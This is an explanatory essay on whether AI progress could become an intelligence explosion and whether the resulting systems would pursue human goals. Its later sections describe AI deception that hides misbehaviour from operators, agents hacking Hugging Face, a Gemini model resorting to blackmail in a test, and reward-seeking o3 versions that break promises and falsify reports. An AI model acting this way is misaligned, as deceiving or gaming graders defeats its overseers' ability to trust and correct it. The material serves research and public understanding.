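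In a more direct test, Claude tries to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Also, someone else had already chosen the goal and how to measure success.

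Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad choice, and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the person or the AI had chosen better. The best model in November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But on 127 other occasions, when the person had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

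OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. An hour of an agent's work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio measures how heavily researchers use agents rather than how much faster research is going.

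OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

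METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time it takes a person, before an AI system succeeds only half the time. Anthropic reports that this length was four minutes for its best model in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, published in February 2026, estimated that the length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because part of the recent gain came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards successful outputs.

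METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best systems, since the longest take a person about 16 hours. Ord's more basic objection is that even an infinite task length would only mean that AI never failed at this kind of task. AI could still lack other abilities that research needs, such as creativity or learning from a few examples.

AI also does worse in ordinary jobs than its test scores suggest. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

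### Is progress already accelerating?

These measures describe what goes into research, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI itself improves faster as a result. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out, and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

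METR's best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of this came from people using AI as an assistant, and little from AI working alone. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The doubling should be treated with caution for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years that METR used for comparison. An index also has no natural scale. Ord points out that the progress of chess programs looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential if measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October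 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

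A new kind of model can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation for METR's result, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models first appeared.

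Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. In March, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive, and the company argued that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed, and guessed that researchers working about 5 times faster would be enough. METR's finding supports the lower figure. Progress seems to have roughly doubled, mostly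 because of AI, when even the staff's generous estimate of their productivity gain was only 12 times.

### How close is full automation?

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. If AI made researchers twice as effective and then stopped improving their work, progress would continue at twice the old speed but would not accelerate further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), which METR summarises on its website, the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues examine when the process would keep accelerating by itself. What they call self-sustaining acceleration begins when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

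In September, before METR published its findings, Chan and colleagues relied on this work to judge that AI had not reached the threshold but was probably approaching it. Locating the threshold more precisely would require figures that companies keep private, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

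Predictions of when AI will do all the research mostly fall within the next few years, but they refer to different events:

- **Weeks-long tasks in 2027.** Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, think AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks by then. They give no date for AI that builds its own successor, and consider it possible but not inevitable.
- **An automated AI researcher by March 2028.** This is OpenAI's target. The system would still work under human supervision.
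- **Research projects that take months, by mid-2028.** Chan and colleagues get this date by extending the recent trend in METR's task lengths. They say people should take full automation within the next few years seriously.
- **Full recursive self-improvement by late 2027.** In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away.

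OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a neutral forecast of full automation, and a company that needs investors has reasons to sound ambitious. The extrapolations assume that a trend of two or three years will continue, and that the last few tasks will be no harder to automate than the rest. Judging what to work on might be one of those last tasks. However, recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

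Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion. Progress would probably jump when millions of AI researchers started work, but if r is below 1, progress would then slow as they ran out of easy improvements.

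## Could takeoff be gradual, and would that protect people?

Several things could slow AI progress after full automation. Easy improvements might run out, and a company might lack computers for experiments or data for training. A few tasks might resist automation and delay everything else. Millions of AI researchers might get in one another's way, and a new model might still take months to train. If these obstacles slow progress enough, takeoff will last years or decades. That would weaken the claim that AI will advance too fast for people to correct their mistakes, if people use the extra time.

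### Not enough computers for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If software improves but the supply of chips stays the same, there will be many more AI researchers sharing the same chips. More thought could make up for scarce chips if it led to better-chosen experiments, but not if every important idea needed a huge test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour and compute replace each other, which is called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, software alone can cause an explosion if r is above 1, the same condition as in the growth model. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research, however many researchers there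 are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| | Baseline version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Compute of any kind | Experiments close to the size of the largest models |
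| Its price compared with wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10, statistically no different from 0 |
| Could software alone cause an explosion? | Yes, if r is above 1 | Very unlikely |

Both versions are based on companies spending a growing share of their research money on compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so in the baseline version companies are switching to the cheaper input. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them.

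The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024, in which final training took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, implies a much higher ratio. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, just below the level that an explosion requires.

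The central question is how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs and might learn to do it better, though some ideas that work at a small scale may fail at frontier scale.

A compute bottleneck would not stop progress, because companies keep buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, September version) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Progress tied to that rate would be very fast by the standards of other industries, but it would not be an explosion.

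### Tasks that resist automation

The work that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up a whole project. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, AI makes one fifth of a project go 20 times as fast, but the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks that only humans can do limit research output, and adding compute or more copies of the same AI does not raise that limit. It rises only if AI becomes more capable and takes over some of those tasks. The limit therefore affects when an explosion could start more than what happens after full automation.

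Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. Takeoff would look gradual for most of that time, with the sharpest acceleration near the end. However, Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

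In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an explosion. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without making something else worse. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance.

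The evidence since then is mixed. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve a small model through post-training. Lambert expected progress on it to become misleading very quickly. Import AI (2026) reports best scores of 9.9% for a model from September 2025, 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. With more compute, the August system's models also did better overall than the official, human-tuned version of one small model. That is more progress than Lambert's account would suggest, though tuning a small model is far easier than tuning a frontier one.

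*CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can improve AI agents over several rounds, fits Lambert's view better. In 25 of the 28 runs that beat the starting system, the first step brought the largest gain. The AI could improve a system once but had trouble building on its own improvement, the ability an intelligence explosion depends on most.

Progress could also come in spurts, which might look like the start of an explosion while they last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI speeds up work on some of the algorithms behind a model but not on others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training becomes twice as efficient, and then the gains stop until AI can improve the other process.

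### Limits on working in parallel

Even if an AI could do every research task, running a million copies of it might not speed up research much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Standard growth models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already a billion of them.

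Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as software that manages a team of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the standard model. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves much more slowly, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

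AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's notes immediately. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. Lambert expects agents to propose similar solutions, and adds that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. AI could assign the tasks itself, but Lambert thinks it would soon struggle to come up with enough useful ones too.

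Nobody has measured the ceiling at which extra research agents mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes finding it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. He doesn't predict that the ceiling will delay an intelligence explosion, and he expects automation to greatly accelerate research in any case.

Some steps in AI development have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are. The longest is probably the training run. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid a long run. A company could keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use better algorithms to reach the same capability with less training. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow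 an intelligence explosion.

### Not enough data

Companies could also run short of data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI more skilled than they are. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has much the same advantage, but in biology an AI may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.

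A shortage of data would slow some abilities more than others, and AI research might be among the least affected. Researchers seem to worry more about compute than about data. Of the 25 interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 11 raised compute as a possible limit and five raised data.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally against the idea of an explosion, in which self-improving AI becomes more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing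 it to be physically possible is nowhere near enough.

Rapid growth often stops. In a famous 1960 model, world population would become infinite by 2026 if past trends continued. Instead, growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

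Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply those extra researchers quickly. At the current growth rate of effective compute, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little over a year (somewhat longer excluding growth from extra spending on hardware). This is a good answer to the claim that research at its present pace must slow down. It's less convincing for an explosion, because ideas get harder to find with each discovery rather than with each year, so AI that made discoveries ten times as fast would also use up the easy ones that much sooner.

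Thorstad is right that evidence of acceleration today doesn't show that it will last through many orders of magnitude. But most people could end up worse off even without a singularity. An AI could help a small group seize a country, or replace most workers, without being as far above humans as humans are above mice.

### Are the brakes strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these forces in a rough test, based on how much each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research. By their estimate, progress becomes self-sustaining if a point adds at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

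The forces slowing progress were therefore still stronger than those speeding it up, especially if the fourfold figure is too high, as Cunningham and colleagues think. But the effect of each point is probably growing, and the threshold is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that efficiency grows exactly as fast as research effort. If efficiency grew 1.5 times as fast, the threshold would be about 10%. Forecasters in a study by METR also thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%.

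Besides improving its own software, AI could design better chips or run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. If these judgements are right, weak returns in software might postpone an explosion rather than prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says feedback loops outside software might take five to 20 years to transform the world.

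### Fast AI in a slow world

AI could improve quickly while most of society changes slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", think its effects will arrive only as quickly as people and organisations change how they work. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Early evidence from businesses fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

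Speeding up one stage of a job can also move the delay to another. If AI helped scientists think of hypotheses faster than they could test them, the untested ones would pile up. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an AI agent that looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. A smarter agent chooses better hypotheses, but every test takes a fixed time. An agent that chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they are in software. When each test took 100 times longer, as it might in a laboratory, it needed 902. Requiring permission for a tenth of the steps in the software case cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

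These results depend heavily on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. A clever enough AI might replace some laboratory work with computer simulation, or design one experiment that replaces ten. Luuk also acknowledges that the protection is much weaker for work done entirely on computers, including hacking and much AI research.

Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. An employer who hesitates to buy AI gives staff more time in their jobs. But that hesitation doesn't limit an AI system that escapes from its developer's computers, or a company that uses its best model internally. If the companies that build AI use it fully while everybody else takes ten years to catch up, slow adoption might even help concentrate power.

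Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad acceleration. AI might keep getting better at research on algorithms, mathematics and programming without improving as fast at most other work. The economy would then look fairly normal even as a few organisations gained extraordinary abilities in those fields.

Human institutions can also slow AI. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Lambert adds that people will keep deciding who gets a company's chips, since they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of compute entirely on their own. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly. It also leaves those decisions to a small number of people.

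### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Part of the debate about takeoff is over whether one project would get far ahead of the others. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project, perhaps quite a small one, could improve its system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress would come from many modest innovations, most of which would spread as teams copied and traded with one another, so no project would get very far ahead.

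Hanson did not expect the change to be slow. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an essay from the same year, he suggested that the world economy might go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every week to month. His argument gives some reason to think that people would be protected from rule by a single AI system or company, but little reason to think that those who can't adapt that quickly would be protected.

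Frontier AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Building it takes billions of dollars and thousands of staff, and rivals copy one another's ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. However, the same lag matters more when progress is faster. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

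Close competition between companies also doesn't give most people any power. Lambert, who rejects fast takeoff, expects two or perhaps three companies to form an oligopoly, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. These companies might limit one another's power and still ignore everyone else.

### Would people get a warning, and would they act on it?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential case for slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

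Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one and will already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. This could protect people in three ways. They would see serious problems while AI was still weak enough to correct, governments would learn from the upheaval that something bigger was coming, and the first developer of a very powerful AI would face rivals with systems nearly as good.

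Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021, in an exchange that he and Christiano later published. He accepts that some weaker system will always come first, but denies that its effect must be in proportion to its strength. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it gave little warning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used little new technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played the game.

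Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have achieved far less than 10% of what humans have. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks the example shows that a small change in design can produce a mind that is good at a huge range of new things, whatever evolution was selecting for. Neither argument proves much about today's models, because developers train them very differently from how evolution shaped brains.

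Yudkowsky's most worrying example is an AI that gets better at deception. While it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would have a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it misbehaving. Once it could hide everything, it would lose that reason, and its behaviour would change suddenly even if its abilities had improved smoothly. The operators might have taken the weaker system's good behaviour as evidence that it was safe. This is the best reason to doubt that gradual progress will allow people to correct their mistakes, though it applies only to AI that has harmful goals and understands its situation well enough to hide them.

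People can also ignore a clear warning. Yudkowsky points to Covid, a disaster that unfolded over many months. In his view, governments still let regulators work at a leisurely pace and failed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. Covid is an imperfect example, because governments also reacted strongly, closing schools and borders within weeks, though not in the ways he thought most useful.

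Events since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI has improved through many intermediate models, as Christiano expected, and some, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, have misbehaved in public while they were too weak to do lasting harm. But Yudkowsky also predicted that the economy would stay close to its usual trend until very late, partly because regulation and reluctance would delay the use of AI. The survey of executives is consistent with that. Slow adoption gives workers time, but it also makes an economic boom less likely to come as a warning to everybody before AI becomes dangerous.

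### What a gradual takeoff would change

A gradual takeoff weakens the premise about speed more than any other part of the pessimistic argument, but the premise still holds if the takeoff is too fast for people to correct serious mistakes. Even in a gradual takeoff lasting five years, a government might need most of that time to agree on a law and put it into effect.

AI takeover becomes less likely if dangerous goals show up in weaker systems and developers find out what caused them. If developers only train the systems until they no longer see the bad behaviour, the extra years of a gradual takeoff may not help. Power concentration also becomes less likely if rivals keep up, though a small lead can grow over many years. Even with several powerful companies, most people could still have no say.

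Gradual disempowerment does not require an intelligence explosion. People could lose their jobs and influence one industry at a time, without any single event alarming enough to make them resist. More time would help only if they used it to secure a share of the gains while they still had bargaining power.

Bad decisions can become irreversible even in a gradual takeoff. Early on, people can still undo one because governments and companies need them. That power shrinks as AI replaces people, whether that takes two years or twenty.

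## Would the resulting AI systems pursue human goals?

However long takeoff lasts, it could end with AI systems that outthink the people who built them. Whether people then keep control depends largely on what those systems aim for. (Obedient systems could still serve a few people at everyone else's expense, which is a separate danger.) Pessimists argue that developers don't know how to give an AI system the goals they want, and that an intelligence explosion would leave them little chance to learn. Optimists reply that today's models mostly do what people intend, and that AI could help solve the remaining problems.

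### The argument from goals

The argument starts from the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A chess program that beats every human still only plays chess. A more general AI might understand human values extremely well without sharing them, as a fraudster understands what his victims want.

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to acquire resources. It can't finish a job if it is switched off, and money, computers and energy help with most jobs. Grace shows how this can turn agents with compatible goals into rivals. Suppose one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each agent has a reason to take it from the other. People could end up competing with a powerful AI for resources in the same way, even if it had no desire to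 harm them.

The last step concerns training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and that may not be the behaviour the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples. An AI agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both scored well in training but would have failed once the coin was moved or the X-rays came from a different hospital.

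Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest version of the case that AI systems would not pursue human goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweet things. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Hardly anybody studying early humans would have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AI systems that want something only loosely related to what developers rewarded. The difference might stay small until a system had enough power to get exactly what it wanted, and by then nobody could correct it.

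The claim about cleverness is the most secure of the three, but it shows only that a capable system could have bad goals. The claim about resources depends on how far into the future a system's goals extend. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. An AI whose goals ended with its current task would have little reason to take over anything, but companies are training agents to work on longer and longer tasks.

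The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about training. Evolution is an imperfect guide to training because it involves no deliberate correction, whereas developers who notice an unwanted desire in an AI system in time can try to remove it.

### Why the goals might turn out well

Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile. If somebody listed everything people care about but forgot boredom, the best possible future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that leaving out boredom is like leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators almost never do, because they learn from a huge number of real faces. An AI that learned human values from examples would probably get some slightly wrong rather than omit one entirely, so its values could well stay within the range that people hold.

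Grace accepts that this reassurance would fail if an AI hid its goals, as in Yudkowsky's example of deception. The AI's real goals could then be almost anything, because training would have tested only the goals it pretended to have.

Experience with today's models gives optimists some support. Anthropic describes misalignment in them as rare, and companies would be unlikely to hand over so much of their research to systems that usually failed to do what they were asked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and can be very small if those people choose well. Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone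 does their job.

The objection is fair, because good behaviour from a model that people can still switch off is consistent with both the optimistic account and the pessimistic one, in which problems appear later.

### What an explosion adds

Bad goals would be a problem at any speed of AI development, but an intelligence explosion would make them harder to find, because people would do less of the work and have less time to check it. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than the staff can review it. The company now has another copy of Claude read every proposed change, and it found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Checking the goals of a new model is harder than checking code. If a thorough test took a month and a new generation arrived every week, each system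 would be several generations out of date by the time its test was finished.

Errors could also pass from each system to the next. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

Suppose each generation of AI systems preserves 98% of what its developers intended. After 20 generations, about 67% (0.98^20) would remain. If people caught and fixed nine in ten of the errors, each generation would preserve 99.8%, and about 96% would remain after 20 generations.

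| Errors caught and fixed | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| Half | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| None | 90% | 67% | 36% |

An intelligence explosion could push developers towards the bottom right of this table by fitting more generations of AI systems into a year and leaving less time to check each one.

The percentages are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a goal has survived. Some errors might cancel out, and one bad error might matter more than all the rest. The calculation also assumes that each generation learns its goals from the one before. If developers instead trained every generation against the same human standard, a 2% error would stay at about 2%.

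But models already learn a lot from older models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers but had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It had three "hereditary traits" that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The confusion and the blackmail came largely from the older "teacher" model that had written the example answers.

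Filtering out the bad examples worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of questions, deleting the teacher's answers left both traits in place, but replacing those answers with another model's removed the traits. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which features of the data carry the traits. The same process could help developers, though, because a teacher with good traits should pass them on too.

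*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an AI judge's traits can pass to a model in training through the judge's scores, even if the model never copies the judge's answers. Developers who let AI systems grade their own successors would therefore also have to check whether the successors had inherited the graders' traits.

### How unwanted traits spread in training

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly and the developers never thought about it. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task sound very confident, and the grader accepts 60% of those attempts but only 50% of the rest. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success, confident attempts will make up about 55% of all attempts after one round of training and 86% after ten.

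*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest test, a small program chose among 16 actions in response to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but traits still became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones.

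Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that, may be the trait that matters most for alignment. In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), predicts that if compute stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking is one of these, because every training task has a grader. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

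Developers usually correct narrow mistakes by varying the training tasks. For example, an agent that always runs right to reach a coin will lose points if the coin sometimes appears on the left. But a reward-seeking model can adapt to each new task and keep scoring well, so varied training won't correct its pursuit of reward.

### Testing for reward-seeking

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They used AI to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned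 the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping that promise and finishing a programming task.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one run of reinforcement learning. This is how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
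|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Training on them showed that it would become honest if it thought the grader wanted honesty, even while it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Such a model could do very well on a test of honesty and still lie when it thought nobody was grading it.

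Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. They also tried harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed much less during training when the conflict was between two of these other parties, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply easier to influence. The trend was strong in some sets of tasks but weak or uncertain in others.

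Training a model to cheat also made it shift its output further towards the grader's preferences. In a test of programming style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they don't show how often a released model would lie. The effect may also not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

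### Agents working in teams
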